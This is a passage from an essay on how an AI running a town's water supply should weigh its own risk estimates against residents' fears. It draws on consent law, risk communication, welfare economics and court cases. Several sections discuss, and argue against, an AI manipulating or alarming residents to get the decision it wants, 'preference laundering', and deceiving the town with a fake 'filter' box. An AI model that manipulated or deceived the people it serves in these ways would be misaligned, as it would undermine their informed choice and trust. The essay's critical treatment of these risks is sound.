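In *On the Possibility of an Anti-Paternalist Behavioural Welfare Economics*, Thoma (2021) defends a careful version of this idea. Her example is a vegetarian with a sweet tooth who skips the mince pies in a cafeteria because she doesn't know they are sweet and meat-free. An economist who wants to defer to the vegetarian's interests can disregard that choice, because it doesn't serve the vegetarian's own ends. Thoma draws on a test by the economist Douglas Bernheim, which counts a choice as a mistake only if it rests on a description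 of the options that conflicts with information *available to the chooser*, and the chooser would otherwise have chosen differently.

If a company keeps the AI's data private, the residents' fear may not conflict with anything they could have known, and then they haven't made a mistake in Bernheim's sense. The AI would have to publish its evidence before it could call them mistaken.

Thoma also argues that beliefs and aims are hard to separate, partly because a choice alone rarely reveals the mistake behind it. A resident may refuse the water because she thinks it is deadly, finds the idea of it disgusting, or is cautious about even tiny risks. Thoma writes that evidence of a mistake is hard to get without talking to people.

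The AI could ask people who refuse a risk, "Would you drink this water if the chance of dying really were 1 in 10 million?" A resident who says no has an objection that better statistics won't remove, while one who says "Yes, but I don't believe you" disagrees only about the estimate. People may answer such questions badly, but their answers are better evidence than the AI's guess about why they refused.

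A deeper problem is that learning can change what people want. Thoma imagines someone who would no longer want to read or learn if she knew everything publicly available. We can't infer from this whether she should read now. Someone who spent a year studying water safety might stop caring about dangers that worry her neighbours, either because she understood the dangers better or had grown used to them. Her indifference wouldn't be evidence of what her neighbours really want.

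A person's aims can also be too vague to determine whether she would accept a risk. Suppose a resident's willingness to trade safety for money implies a value of between £1 million and £10 million per death prevented, and she can't be more precise. Then a saving of £50 a year makes up for a yearly risk of death somewhere between 1 in 20,000 and 1 in 200,000. The original estimates of 1 in 10 million and 1 in 1,000 fall well outside this range, so the AI could say with some confidence what each would imply for her. But the estimate of 1 in 100,000, which the AI reached after one of the allowances for error described earlier, falls inside it, so the AI would be inventing a preference if it claimed to know what she would choose.

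The distinction holds despite these objections. The man on the bridge plainly doesn't want to drown, and many mistakes about risk are as simple as his. But the AI should have to show that a refusal comes from a false belief and that correcting the belief would change the person's answer.

### When the AI can't get everyone's consent

Medical consent works partly because one patient can have an operation while another refuses it. The town's residents share a single water supply. If each of the 10,000 residents had only a 1 in 1,000 chance of refusing a change to it, the chance that all of them would agree would be about 1 in 22,000. The AI could send bottled water to twenty people who refused, but it could hardly do so for two thousand.

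A government can't provide some goods, such as clean air, to one person without providing them to everyone. Feinberg thinks it may tax unwilling citizens to pay for these goods if going without them would be a harm. That would justify making everyone pay for filters, but it doesn't so easily justify exposing unwilling residents to a danger so that their neighbours can save money.

This changes the moral position in the trusting town. Paternalism means overriding people's choices for their own good. Mill's man was risking only his own life, but a majority that votes for the cheap source also endangers the residents who voted against it and the children who had no vote. If the AI keeps the source closed, it overrides the majority but also protects these other people.

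Sometimes there is no time to ask anyone. American and British courts allow doctors to treat unconscious patients who urgently need treatment, and the D.C. Circuit added that the harm from waiting must be greater than any harm the treatment threatens. Likewise, an AI that detects poison in a reservoir can close it at once if there is no time to ask. A self-driving car with half a second to swerve can't consult anybody either, but its makers had years to ask the public how it should weigh one person's danger against another's, so they can't use the emergency as a reason for not asking.

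### Would they have agreed?

When real consent isn't available, people often appeal to hypothetical consent, which is what those affected *would* agree to under suitable conditions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of compulsory seat belts. We know we tend to give too little weight to future benefits, so we might agree in advance to a law that makes us wear seat belts.

Whether someone would hypothetically consent to a risk depends on what we imagine she believes about it. If an imagined resident of the frightened town keeps her actual estimate, she refuses the cheap source, and relying on her hypothetical consent amounts to deferring to her estimate. If she has the AI's estimate, she probably accepts the source, and the AI is acting on its own estimate while claiming her permission. In the trusting town the answers are reversed. Hypothetical consent therefore can't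 decide whose estimate to use, because someone has to choose an estimate before asking what she would say.

To win damages, Montgomery had to show that a warning would have changed her decision, and the answer depended on which risk the courts considered. The Scottish courts asked what she would have done if told of the tiny risk of a grave injury, and weren't persuaded that she would have had a caesarean. The UK Supreme Court asked what she would have done if told of the 9–10% risk of stuck shoulders, and concluded that she probably would have had one. It relied heavily on McLellan's own evidence that any diabetic patient told of that risk would have asked for a caesarean.

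In *Canterbury* the American judges asked what a *prudent* person in the patient's position would have decided, rather than what the patient would have decided, because an injured patient's answer is a guess influenced by the injury. This test is easier to apply, but the prudent person's decision may differ from the patient's. Lady Hale mentions women who value natural birth so highly that they accept extra danger for it, which a prudent stranger might not do.

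In a third version, the imagined resident sees the AI's evidence and judges it for herself. This version fits the law best, since doctors must give patients information and patients may disbelieve it. But she might distrust the company, or remember the tannery, and so could reasonably reach a higher estimate than the AI's. To find out whether she would, the AI would usually have to show real residents its evidence and ask them, which would make the imagined resident unnecessary.

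Hypothetical consent is most dangerous when it replaces an answer that someone has given. A doctor could have said that Thirumalesh would have agreed to palliative care if she had accepted her prognosis. Perhaps she would have, but she was awake and saying that she wanted to "die trying to live". An unconscious patient has given no such answer, and neither have the sleeping residents, so the AI can reasonably assume that they would want a poisoned reservoir closed overnight, and ask them in the morning what to do next.

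## Can the AI close the gap by explaining the risk?

If the AI explained its estimate well, the residents might come to share it, or they might find a mistake in it. Either way, the disagreement would end and nobody would have to choose between the two estimates. Experts have been trying to settle disputes over risk this way for about fifty years.

### From publishing numbers to sharing the work

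The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff (1995), in *Risk Perception and Communication Unplugged*, describes seven strategies that experts tried, roughly in order, hoping each time that the latest would be enough. They got the numbers right but kept them private, published the numbers, explained them, compared the risk with others that people already accepted, pointed out the benefits, learned to be polite, and made the public partners in the work. The later strategies add to the earlier ones, so partners still need correct numbers.

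The water AI could easily repeat the early mistakes. If it calculates carefully but tells nobody, residents who hear about the new source will wonder what it was hiding. If it then publishes "0.0000001", few will know how to interpret the number. It might next point out that driving is far more dangerous than the water. Fischhoff warns that such comparisons tend to backfire, because people accept large risks for large benefits but have no reason to accept even a small risk that brings them no benefit. A guide for chemical plant managers included a table of such comparisons with a warning, in capitals, that using it could severely damage their credibility.

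Partnership is partly about respect, but residents also know things that the analysis needs, such as how much tap water they drink and whether their neighbours would obey a notice to boil it.

The US National Research Council developed this idea in its 1996 report *Understanding Risk*. The report distinguishes analysis, which uses rigorous and repeatable methods to answer factual questions, from deliberation, in which people discuss an issue, weigh evidence and try to persuade one another. It recommends combining the two at every step, including the choice of what to study, because experts may otherwise do sound research on the wrong questions.

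That happened at Yucca Mountain in Nevada, the proposed site for America's nuclear waste. According to the National Academies, studies of possible leaks convinced many technical experts but few Nevadans. A common objection, which no study of leaks could answer, was that Nevada had no nuclear power plants and already hosted the country's nuclear tests. In East Liverpool, Ohio, test burns meant to reduce uncertainty about a waste incinerator's risks only increased the controversy. Some neighbours feared that the government would spend too much on construction and testing to refuse the incinerator, whatever the results. The water AI would invite the same suspicion if it laid the pipes to the new source before consulting anyone.

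The council's advice is sensible, but it rests mostly on case studies. The National Academies acknowledge that there was little systematic knowledge about which kinds of participation work, and that people who profit from delay can exploit calls for more discussion.

### Percentages and people

There is better evidence on how to present numbers. The standard exercise is about screening for breast cancer. Suppose 1% of the women screened have cancer. The test detects 80% of cancers, but it also gives a positive result for 10% of the women who don't have cancer. If a woman tests positive, how likely is she to have cancer? With percentages, the answer requires Bayes' theorem:

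P(cancer if positive) = (0.01 × 0.8) / (0.01 × 0.8 + 0.99 × 0.1) ≈ 7.5%

Natural frequencies present the same facts as counts of people. Out of 1,000 women, 10 have cancer, and 8 of those 10 test positive. Of the 990 without cancer, 99 test positive. So 8 of the 107 women who test positive have cancer, again about 7.5%. The earlier calculation about 10,000 towns that might complain about their water used the same method.

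*Why Can Only 24% Solve Bayesian Reasoning Problems in Natural Frequencies* (Weber, Binder and Krauss, 2018) cites a meta-analysis in which 4% of people solved such problems with probabilities and 24% with natural frequencies. In *Natural frequencies improve Bayesian reasoning in simple and complex inference tasks*, medical students' performance rose from 7% to 45% with natural frequencies. A diagram can help further. In *Natural frequency trees improve diagnostic efficiency in Bayesian reasoning*, 42% of answers were correct with natural frequencies in plain text and 60% with a tree that showed how the groups divide.

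Many people still fail, and Weber and colleagues found that many participants turned the counts back into probabilities and tried to calculate with those. *Risk expression using likelihood ratios and natural frequencies in Bayesian inference tasks* reports that odds are clearer than natural frequencies when one test follows another. An AI that can talk to each resident should therefore try more than one format.

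Relative risks cause a different confusion. A risk that doubles from one in a million to two in a million has increased by only one in a million. *Randomized trial of dentists’ understanding* described a disease in which 4 in 100 untreated patients lose several teeth. Some dentists read that treatment reduced this risk by 25%, or by 50% with antibiotics. Many concluded that it would save 25 or 50 patients in every 100, but the correct answers were 1 and 2. Absolute numbers helped only slightly, and most dentists got the answer wrong in either format.

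### What "unlikely" means

Describing a risk in words avoids the arithmetic but is much less precise. *Regulatory Interventions for Package Inserts and Patient Medication Information* describes a study of 120 patients taking statins, drugs that lower cholesterol. Patients who read that a side effect was "rare" put its chance at 18% on average, while those who read the equivalent number put it at 2.1%. In European drug leaflets, "rare" means less than 0.1%, so both groups' estimates were far too high.

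An AI that talks to residents also has to choose the right words for how likely a danger is. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil, July 2026) tested nine language models on this. The researchers created 100 imaginary predictions, with most likely values from 5% to 95% and varying precision, and gave the models 100 sample probabilities from each. For each prediction, the models chose one of seven phrases for how likely the event was, from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain", and one of seven for how certain the prediction was. The researchers repeated this for six subjects, including floods, cancer and restaurants, and at ten settings of randomness.

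Most models usually chose the same phrase when they saw the same prediction again. The researchers scored calibration by whether a model used stronger phrases for higher numbers, and lowered the score if it left some phrases unused. On likelihood, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 0.96 out of 1, two versions of the Qwen3 model scored 0.78 and 0.70, and the rest did worse. On certainty, no model scored above 0.40. Giving the models the key statistics already calculated didn't help, so the difficulty seems to be choosing the words.

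The poor results on certainty are partly due to the scoring. A model lost marks if it never used the phrase "completely uncertain", but the phrase hardly suited any of the predictions, since even the least precise had nearly all their samples within about 15 percentage points of the centre. When Cerda-Mardini and colleagues scored certainty by the spread of each prediction instead, GPT-5.4's score rose from 0.37 to 0.57. Most of the nine models were also small, and all had to use fixed phrases, whereas a real chatbot can explain at length.

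For the water town, the words themselves are a bigger problem than the model's choice among them. The UN's climate panel, the IPCC, uses "exceptionally unlikely" for anything from 0 to 1%. Both sides' estimates fall in that range:

| Way of describing the risk | AI's estimate | Residents' estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly probability for each resident | 0.0000001 | 0.001 |
| Deaths in the town | 1 in a thousand years | 10 a year |
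| Benefit of filters that remove 99% of the hazard | 99% less risk | 99% less risk |
| IPCC phrase | Exceptionally unlikely | Exceptionally unlikely |

Only the first two rows show that there is any disagreement, and the second is much easier to picture. The AI should use it.

### Understanding the estimate without believing it

Participants in the experiments on formats had no reason to doubt the figures. The residents, however, might understand the AI's estimate of one death in a thousand years and still not believe it.

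People can have good reason to distrust an AI's assurances. Suppose a resident thinks there is a 10% chance that the source is dangerous, so that among 100 towns like hers, 10 would have a dangerous source. She suspects that an AI whose owner profits from the cheap source would call half of the dangerous ones safe. Then 5 of the 95 towns told that their source is safe are in danger, and the AI's assurance should lower her estimate only to about 5%. If an independent laboratory would miss just one dangerous source in a hundred, the same assurance from the laboratory should lower it to about 0.1%. Hearing from the laboratory should reassure her much more than a better-worded explanation from the AI. A UK government review of research on hazard warnings likewise found that extra information may not change people's decisions, and that trust in whoever provides it can be particularly important.

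People may also continue to disagree because their values differ. Fischhoff points out that hazards may rank differently if experts count years of life lost instead of deaths, because this gives more weight to the deaths of young people. Two residents could accept all the AI's figures and still disagree about which count matters.

### What the AI gains by changing minds

If the AI must act on the residents' estimate, it can change what it is allowed to do by changing that estimate. Suppose it has to keep the filters, at £500,000 a year, until the residents' average estimate falls below HSE's limit of 1 in 10,000. If £50,000 spent on friendly conversations could lower the estimate that far, removing the filters would save that much in about five weeks. An AI rewarded only for saving money would have the same incentive even if the water were dangerous.

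Even a well-intentioned AI can have a reason to exaggerate the risk. In the trusting town, an AI that expects ten deaths a year but must defer to the residents can prevent those deaths only by alarming the residents. If the honest figures don't alarm them enough, it could save lives by exaggerating.

An AI that acts only on its own estimate doesn't need to change anyone's mind, but it has less reason to listen. It might still ask about the tannery, because the answer could improve its estimate. It would gain nothing by hearing that residents feel ignored unless they could replace it, in which case it would have a reason to soothe them.

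Such an AI could manipulate people without being designed to. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) argues that most systems that work with people will affect their preferences, intentionally or not, and that ignoring this influence doesn't solve the problem. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) uses the term "preference laundering" for a system that appears to serve people's wishes while shaping those wishes to suit its own objectives. If the water AI learned from residents' ratings of its answers, it might learn to tell them not to worry because they liked hearing it.

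### How persuasive are chatbots?

The incentive matters only if AI can change people's minds. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 19 language models try to persuade 76,977 British adults about 707 political issues. Compared with a control group, the average conversation moved opinions by 9.4 points on a 100-point scale. The researchers estimate that a system combining the most persuasive features would move them by 15.9 points, or 26.5 among people who initially disagreed. In a follow-up with GPT-4o, about 40% of the effect remained after a month.

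The models persuaded people mainly by giving them a lot of information. Tailoring arguments to the individual added less than one point. But the methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. When the researchers told a recent version of GPT-4o to concentrate on facts and evidence, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. Falsehoods don't seem to have caused the extra persuasion, because telling another model to make things up didn't make it significantly more persuasive. The errors may come from producing so many claims.

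People are poor at noticing when this happens. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, asked Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. A version of GPT-4o without its usual safeguards then argued for or against it. Belief rose by 13.6 points on a 100-point scale when the AI argued for the theory and fell by 12.1 when it argued against. Participants rated the arguments for the theories as stronger, although more of the claims in them were false. So if the water AI persuades the residents, that is not evidence that it was right.

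A simple instruction to use only accurate arguments helped a good deal with standard GPT-4o. The model then raised belief by only 4.6 points when it argued for a theory, but still lowered belief by 11 points when it argued against one. It could still mislead people by choosing true facts that suggested a false conclusion. Rebutting the false claims in a second conversation also worked well, and left people believing the theories less than they had at the start.

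These experiments mostly measured paid participants' opinions minutes after a conversation, and the participants in the conspiracy study had chosen subjects they were unsure about. Frightened residents may be harder to persuade. In *Brief Large Language Model–Based Chatbot Conversations and Parental Intentions for HPV Vaccination*, Sehgal, Rai and colleagues (2025) studied a decision with real consequences. They assigned 1,297 parents to talk with a chatbot, read official leaflets or do neither. The chatbot made parents more willing to vaccinate their children, but no more than the leaflets did, and its effect had disappeared after 45 days. Neither the chatbot nor the leaflets increased reported vaccinations.

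### Informing or manipulating?

In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) distinguish rational persuasion, which offers relevant facts and sound reasons that people can examine, from manipulation, which bypasses or undermines their ability to reason. They gave Google's Gemini 3 Pro a hidden goal and told it not to deceive anyone. In conversations about public policy, 8.8% of its responses still used tactics such as appeals to fear or guilt. When they told it to use such tactics, the figure rose to 30.3%, but the model was no better at changing people's views on policy. Counting the tactics therefore doesn't show how much an AI influences people.

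Checking that each statement is true isn't enough either. Suppose the AI tells the frightened town that thousands of other towns drink unfiltered water and that all 400 of its samples were clean. Both statements may be true, but the AI has misled the residents if it leaves out that none of the samples came from near the tannery.

It is also not enough for the AI to admit that it wants to persuade people. Nature Asia (2025) describes election experiments in which participants knew that a chatbot would try to persuade them. *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* (Science News) reports that the chatbot changed their views anyway.

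A better test is whether the AI would have presented the same facts the same way if it had wanted the residents to reach the opposite conclusion. An AI that wanted the filters would have mentioned the tannery. The AI should also describe the risk in the same format in both towns, rather than saying "one death in a thousand years" to reassure one and "a hundred times the risk" to alarm the other.

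*DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) proposes another standard, the deliberative poll, in which a random sample of citizens receives balanced material, discusses it in small groups and questions competing experts. The researchers had 4,088 Americans discuss 65 policy proposals from earlier deliberative polls with chatbots that weren't told to persuade them. Opinions tended to move in the same directions as in the polls, but the chatbots didn't narrow the gap between Democrats and Republicans, which the polls had done. Even where opinions moved the same way, people may have changed their minds for different reasons. Private conversations with the AI therefore shouldn't replace meetings where residents hear from one another.

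### A fair attempt

The AI should start by asking residents how they think the water could hurt them and what else bothers them about the switch, early enough for the answers to affect which tests it runs. It can then focus on what matters to the decision. Fischhoff describes an analysis of an artery operation in which only a few of the many possible side effects made a practical difference to whether patients should have it. In the water case, residents need to know the expected deaths with and without filters, the allowance for error, who bears the risk, how much money the switch saves and who gets it. The rest should be available to anyone who wants it.

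Ideally, the independent expert who checks the AI's estimate should also present the evidence to the residents. The town may need money to hire its own expert. If the AI does the explaining, its makers should reward it for how well residents understand the evidence, including the evidence against its view, not for how many agree. Residents can show they understand by stating the AI's estimate, the main reasons for it and its biggest uncertainty, even if they think the estimate is wrong. Anyone who reports a mistake should get a public answer, and the AI should change its estimate if they are right.

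The attempt also needs an end date set in advance, so that the AI can't keep talking until people give in and opponents can't delay the decision indefinitely. The effects of a conversation can fade within weeks, so the town should ask residents for their views again about a month later. If most of them can explain the AI's estimate by then and still reject it, more explanation is unlikely to help.

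## Should mistaken fear count?

Some residents will stay afraid however well the AI explains its estimate. If the AI is right, their fear is mistaken, but they still lose sleep over the water and spend money to avoid it. Economists have argued for decades about what a government should do for such people, often using Happyville, the imaginary town on which the water example is based.

### Happyville

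Portney (1992), in *Trouble in Happyville*, asks readers to imagine being the director of environmental protection in a town of 1,000 adults. The residents all think a natural substance in their drinking water may be causing the town's above-average cancer rate, and each would really pay $1,000 a year to remove it. The world's ten best risk assessors, several of whom work for an activist group, have found no sign that it causes cancer, even at much higher doses. The director has explained this repeatedly and skilfully, but the residents distrust all government officials and remain frightened.

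Portney asks how large the yearly benefits of removing the substance are. Economists generally measure a benefit by what people would pay for it, which here is $1 million. Someone who counts only the cancers prevented would say zero. Portney then changes the story so that the substance comes from industry and the source faces a lawsuit. Would a reader who answered $1 million also support damages of $1 million a year?

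Letting the town buy the treatment is consistent with refusing it the damages. A man may spend $1,000 of his own money on a lucky charm, but he can't make his neighbour pay for it. The citizens' willingness to pay may therefore be a good reason to let them have the treatment, even if it is a bad measure of how much the treatment helps them.

This measure lumps different things together. Part of the $1,000 is for protection from cancer, which the treatment doesn't provide if the assessors are right. Another part may be for peace of mind, which it does provide. If each citizen would pay $100 just to stop worrying, the treatment brings benefits of $100,000 a year.

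### Populist and paternalistic directors

Salanié and Treich compare two directors who both want to maximise the town's welfare. The "populist" works out welfare from the citizens' pessimistic beliefs, and the "paternalist" from his own. (Here "paternalist" refers only to whose beliefs go into the calculation, not to overriding anyone's choices.)

Suppose now that the frightened town of 10,000 from the earlier example can buy a filter that costs $1 million a year, and that it values preventing a death at $10 million. The residents estimate that the filter would prevent ten deaths a year, which is worth $100 million. The AI estimates that it would prevent one death in a thousand years, which is worth $10,000 a year. A populist AI would buy the filter, while a paternalistic one would apparently refuse.

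Salanié and Treich's more surprising result is that the paternalist may buy the filter too, because he must consider how citizens respond. If fear makes each resident spend $150 a year on bottled water, the town spends $1.5 million a year avoiding a danger that the AI thinks is tiny. A filter that ended this spending would pay for itself even by the AI's estimate.

It may not be the best way to end the spending, though. An information campaign that costs $100,000 a year and halves the spending would do better:

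| Option | Yearly cost | Saved on bottled water | Value of deaths prevented | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filter | $1,000,000 | $1,500,000 | $10,000 | $510,000 |
| Campaign | $100,000 | $750,000 | $0 | $650,000 |
| Both | $1,100,000 | $1,500,000 | $10,000 | $410,000 |

Once the campaign has halved the spending, the filter would save only $760,000 and no longer be worth buying.

These results depend on how people react. The campaign beats the filter only if it cuts the spending by at least 41%. The effects of persuasion often fade, and if the AI had to run the campaign four times a year to keep the spending down, the net gain would fall to $350,000 and the filter would be the better choice.

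The filter covers its cost only if it ends about two thirds of the spending, and residents' fear may not fall as much as the danger does. *Dreadful Possibilities, Neglected Probabilities* describes an experiment that suggests why. When the threat was a $20 penalty, people would pay 18 times as much to avoid a high chance of it as a low one. When the threat stirred strong emotion, the amount hardly varied with the odds. Residents who react this way to poison might keep buying bottles even after hearing that the filter removes 99% of it.

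All of this assumes that the AI is right about the water. If the risk is 1 in 100,000, the AI's estimate after allowing for error, the filter prevents one death every ten years. That is worth $1 million a year, which is what the filter costs, even without counting the bottled water. Officials have also been wrong to reassure people. In Flint, Michigan, some officials tried to play down the water contamination despite growing evidence, and disregarded independent studies that had found high levels of lead, according to Lafayette College's *Hydronarratives*. An AI should check residents' reasons for their fear before treating it as mistaken.

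### A price for fear

Bottled water is only one cost of being afraid. The economist Olof Johansson-Stenman includes fear itself. In the model of Johansson-Stenman (2008), in *Mad cows, terrorism and junk food*, people's well-being depends on both the actual risk and the perceived risk. A simplified version for one resident of the water town might be:

Loss = *p* × *V* + F(*q*) + S(*q*)

Here *p* is the actual yearly chance that the water kills her, *q* is her estimate of that chance, and *V* is the value of preventing her death. F(*q*) is the distress her fear causes, and S(*q*) is what she spends on avoiding the water. The filter may reduce all three terms, but information can reduce only the last two. A populist would replace *p* with *q* in the first term.

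With the AI's estimate, *p* × *V* is $1 a year, and with the resident's it is $10,000. The filter costs $100 per resident, so even if nobody bought bottled water, it would be worth having if it spared each resident $99 worth of fear a year. That is 27 cents a day, a small amount for someone who thinks the tap water may kill her children.

The true amount is difficult but not impossible to find. Regulators already put a price on minor ailments such as headaches and coughs, and they could price a day of fear the same way, by asking people what they would pay to avoid one. It would be better to ask people who are calm, since someone who is panicking might agree to any price. If the average resident is afraid on 20 days a year and a day of fear costs $5, the town's fear costs $1 million a year. The AI would have to measure the fear that remains after people have bought their bottles, because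 some have already paid $150 to feel safe.

The model assumes that policy should serve people's expected welfare rather than their preferences. In an earlier version, *Should policy be concerned with objective or subjective risks?*, Johansson-Stenman (2003) argues openly for this value judgement and accepts that it implies some paternalism. Under this approach, the AI counts the residents' fear as bad for them, as it would a headache, but does not adopt their risk estimate. Residents may find this insulting if they want the AI to treat their belief itself as a reason for acting.

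The model also allows for taxes that correct mistakes. For example, a government might tax fattening food if people underestimate how much it harms them. Similarly, the water AI could propose a tax on bottled water, which the residents overvalue. But the tax would reduce only their spending. Residents who gave up bottled water because of the price would have to drink tap water that still frightened them, so their fear might get worse.

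### The empty box

If fear counts as a harm, the cheapest way to reduce it may be to lie. The AI could install an empty steel box with a green light on it and call it a filter. If the box costs $10,000 a year and everyone believes it works, the town saves $1.5 million on bottled water, for a net gain of $1.49 million, which is more than any honest option in the table achieves.

A defender of the calculation could reply that someone would eventually open the box, and that the residents would then distrust everything the AI told them. This is a good practical reason against the box, but it makes the wrongness of the deception depend on the AI getting caught. The residents want safe water, and feeling safe matters to them largely because they take the feeling as a sign that the water is safe. The AI should therefore rule out deception before it compares harms and benefits. By the same rule,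 if the AI considers a real filter almost useless, it can still install it to relieve people's fear, but it should tell them that this is the reason.

### Does counting fear reward alarm?

A company that sells filters could exploit the AI's method. If it spends $200,000 frightening the town and the residents start buying bottled water, the AI will calculate that it should buy a $1 million filter. In *Risk Perceptions in Regulation, Tort Liability, and the Market*, the economist W. Kip Viscusi argues more broadly that American regulatory policies that begin from people's errors often reinforce them. Buying the filter could reinforce the residents' fear, since many of them would reasonably infer that the AI had found something wrong with the water.

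Acting on fear can cost a lot of money. *Fear Itself*, a 2011 article in Reason, cites research by Viscusi and James Hamilton on Superfund, the US programme for cleaning up toxic waste sites. They put the median cost of preventing one case of cancer there at $388 million. The article contrasts such costs with the $210 that law students would pay to avoid a one-in-a-million risk after reading a gruesome description of cancer. That comes to $210 million per case, so even people the researchers had deliberately upset wouldn't have paid for the median clean-up.

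Viscusi and Gayer (2016), in *Rational Benefit Assessment for an Irrational World*, recommend fostering accurate beliefs when people overestimate a risk. Counting fear also favors the campaign over the filter in the table. The two approaches conflict only when honest information has failed or costs too much. Under Viscusi and Gayer's approach, people then remain afraid, while Johansson-Stenman's supports paying to relieve their fear if the relief is worth the cost.

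The incentive to spread alarm also exists without formal accounting, because elected officials already give frightened voters filters. An explicit calculation at least limits how much spending alarm can cause. In the example, the AI would refuse any filter that cost more than $1.51 million, however loudly people demanded it, whereas a populist would spend up to $100 million. The AI could reduce the incentive further by publishing who paid for the advertisements.

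### Real fear and claimed fear

A resident who dislikes the new water source for its taste, or because she hates the company, may notice that fear gets results. She can then claim to be terrified, and nobody can check directly whether she is. People exaggerate most easily when they know what an answer will win them, so the AI should rely on behaviour where it can. For example, bottled water sales from before anyone announced that fear would count are better evidence than a survey taken afterwards.

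Distress that comes from opposing the project is a harder case. Someone angry about losing a vote can lose as much sleep as someone who fears poison, so if only welfare matters, the AI should count both. But then the losing side in any vote could reopen the decision by being upset enough, and people who accept defeat calmly would count for less. There is a case for not counting this distress, even though it is a real harm, because these people already had their say in the vote.

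Fear of other people raises a more serious problem, because if fear counts in proportion to its strength, the most prejudiced people get the most weight. Neighbourhood groups in the United States have gone to court to stop low-income housing, detention centres and job-training centres, largely because they feared crime and falling property prices. An AI that runs a taxi service might calculate that its passengers feel more comfortable if it never stops in a poor district. If it then refused to stop there, other passengers would learn to fear the district too.

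The AI would do better to leave out fears that treat a group of people as the hazard than only to count what those people lose. Counting the losses of people in the poor district helps, but enough nervous passengers could still outweigh them. People have a claim not to lose homes or taxis because of what others wrongly believe about them, whereas fear of a river wrongs no one. It will sometimes be hard to decide which fears to leave out, for example when people fear catching a disease from patients.

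### Fear as a reason to forbid

Fear is an important part of Robert Nozick's theory of what a state may prohibit. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, he asks why people shouldn't be free to do anything to one another as long as they pay full compensation. Part of his answer is that some acts would frighten people even if they knew they would be compensated. If anyone could break your arm as long as they paid you for the injury, many people would live in fear of it, including people whose arms were never broken. The arm-breakers would compensate their victims, but nobody would compensate the people who were only afraid. A society may therefore forbid such acts outright.

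This argument supports counting fear as a harm separate from the injury people fear. It gives much weaker support to the claim that *mistaken* fear can justify a prohibition, because people in a society that licenses arm-breaking are right to think that someone may break their arms. If any fear could justify a prohibition, people could ban whatever their neighbours did by being afraid of it.

Nozick also thought that people can be owed compensation for what they are prohibited from doing. According to the Fraser Institute's *The Essential Robert Nozick* (2023), he would stop people from privately enforcing their own rights, because this exposes others to the risk of open conflict or just the fear of it, but he thought those people should then be compensated. By a similar principle, if the water town gives up the cheap source because most people are afraid, a resident who was never afraid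 could fairly ask for a lower bill, since she has to pay $100 a year for what she and the AI both regard as $1 worth of safety.

### Three Mile Island

The best-known legal case about fear of a risk began with a real accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. On 28 March 1979, one of the plant's two reactors was badly damaged. The governor advised pregnant women and small children to leave the area, though it turned out that no dangerous radiation had escaped. The other reactor was already shut down for refuelling, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission ordered the company to keep it shut until the Commission had decided whether it was safe to run.

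A residents' group called People Against Nuclear Energy opposed the restart. It argued that the accident had left people with anxiety, helplessness and physical problems such as skin rashes and aggravated ulcers, and that running the other reactor would keep reminding them of the terror they had felt. It also said the region's reputation would drive away doctors, teachers and businesses, and trap the remaining residents in dying communities. The group wanted the Commission to study these effects under the National Environmental Policy Act, which requires federal agencies to assess the environmental impact of their major actions.

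The commissioners split two to two, so the Commission wouldn't consider the claims. One of the opponents, Joseph Hendrie, wrote that Congress had chosen to have nuclear power "even if it makes some people uneasy". The other, John Ahearne, thought the best way to reduce the fear was to make sure the plant was safe. After a fifth commissioner joined, the Commission voted three to two against considering the claims.

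The residents won on appeal in *People Against Nuclear Energy v. United States Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1982). The D.C. Circuit's majority reasoned that the Act covers effects on health, including psychological health. A presidential commission had found that the accident's main health effect was on people's mental health. The Commission objected that distress is hard to quantify, but the judges replied that the Act requires agencies to develop methods for assessing such effects rather than ignore them. They said the residents differed from the neighbours who had objected to housing and detention centres, because a reactor accident had already damaged the residents' health. They ruled that the Commission had to determine whether the restart's psychological effects were serious enough to require a new impact statement.

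The U.S. Supreme Court unanimously reversed this decision in *Metropolitan Edison Co. v. People Against Nuclear Energy* (1983). Justice William Rehnquist wrote that the Act covers only effects with a reasonably close causal connection to a change in the physical environment. The Commission had studied the warm water that restarting the reactor would release into the river, the some fog it would create, and the possible effects of an accident. But the alleged distress came from people's perception of a risk created by the restart, and the Court held that this causal chain was too long.

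This reason doesn't depend on whether the fear was mistaken, since an accurate fear would have failed the same test. The Court noted that the residents thought another accident was much more likely than the Commission did, but it didn't rule on who was right. It also didn't deny that the distress could be real. Justice William Brennan added in a separate opinion that the Act can cover psychological injuries, for example when they result directly from seeing or hearing a physical change, so distress from a plant's noise might count even though dread of the plant would not.

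The Act also requires only that agencies study environmental effects, so the decision didn't forbid the Commission to consider fear. The Court acknowledged that whether a technology's gains are worth its risks may be an important question of public policy, but thought it should be argued through the political process. An AI's operator who cited the case to show that fear doesn't matter would be misreading it.

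The Court's practical worries apply more widely. It doubted that agencies could tell "genuine" claims of psychological damage from distress caused only by disagreement with a policy, and it feared that they would have to spend scarce money on psychiatric expertise. An AI that already talks to every household could ask about fear cheaply, which weakens the second worry, but it would still have trouble telling frightened residents from angry ones.

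### Neighbours, power lines and house prices

Courts have disagreed about whether people can recover money or stop a project because of unfounded fear. In *Everett v. Paschall* (1910), homeowners in Washington state sued over a tuberculosis hospital in their neighbourhood. The state's supreme court ordered the hospital to close, although it accepted that the danger of infection was slight. The court considered whether the dread existed and affected how people behaved, not whether science supported it. Its ruling gave legal force to fear of other people, who were patients in need of somewhere to stay.

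Michigan's supreme court took the opposite view in *Adkins v. Thomas Solvent Co.* (1992), which raised a question close to Portney's about damages. Chemicals from a business had polluted groundwater but never reached the land of some nearby owners, who sued because the publicity had lowered their property values. The court rejected their claim, holding that unfounded fear of contamination wasn't a significant interference with their use of the land.

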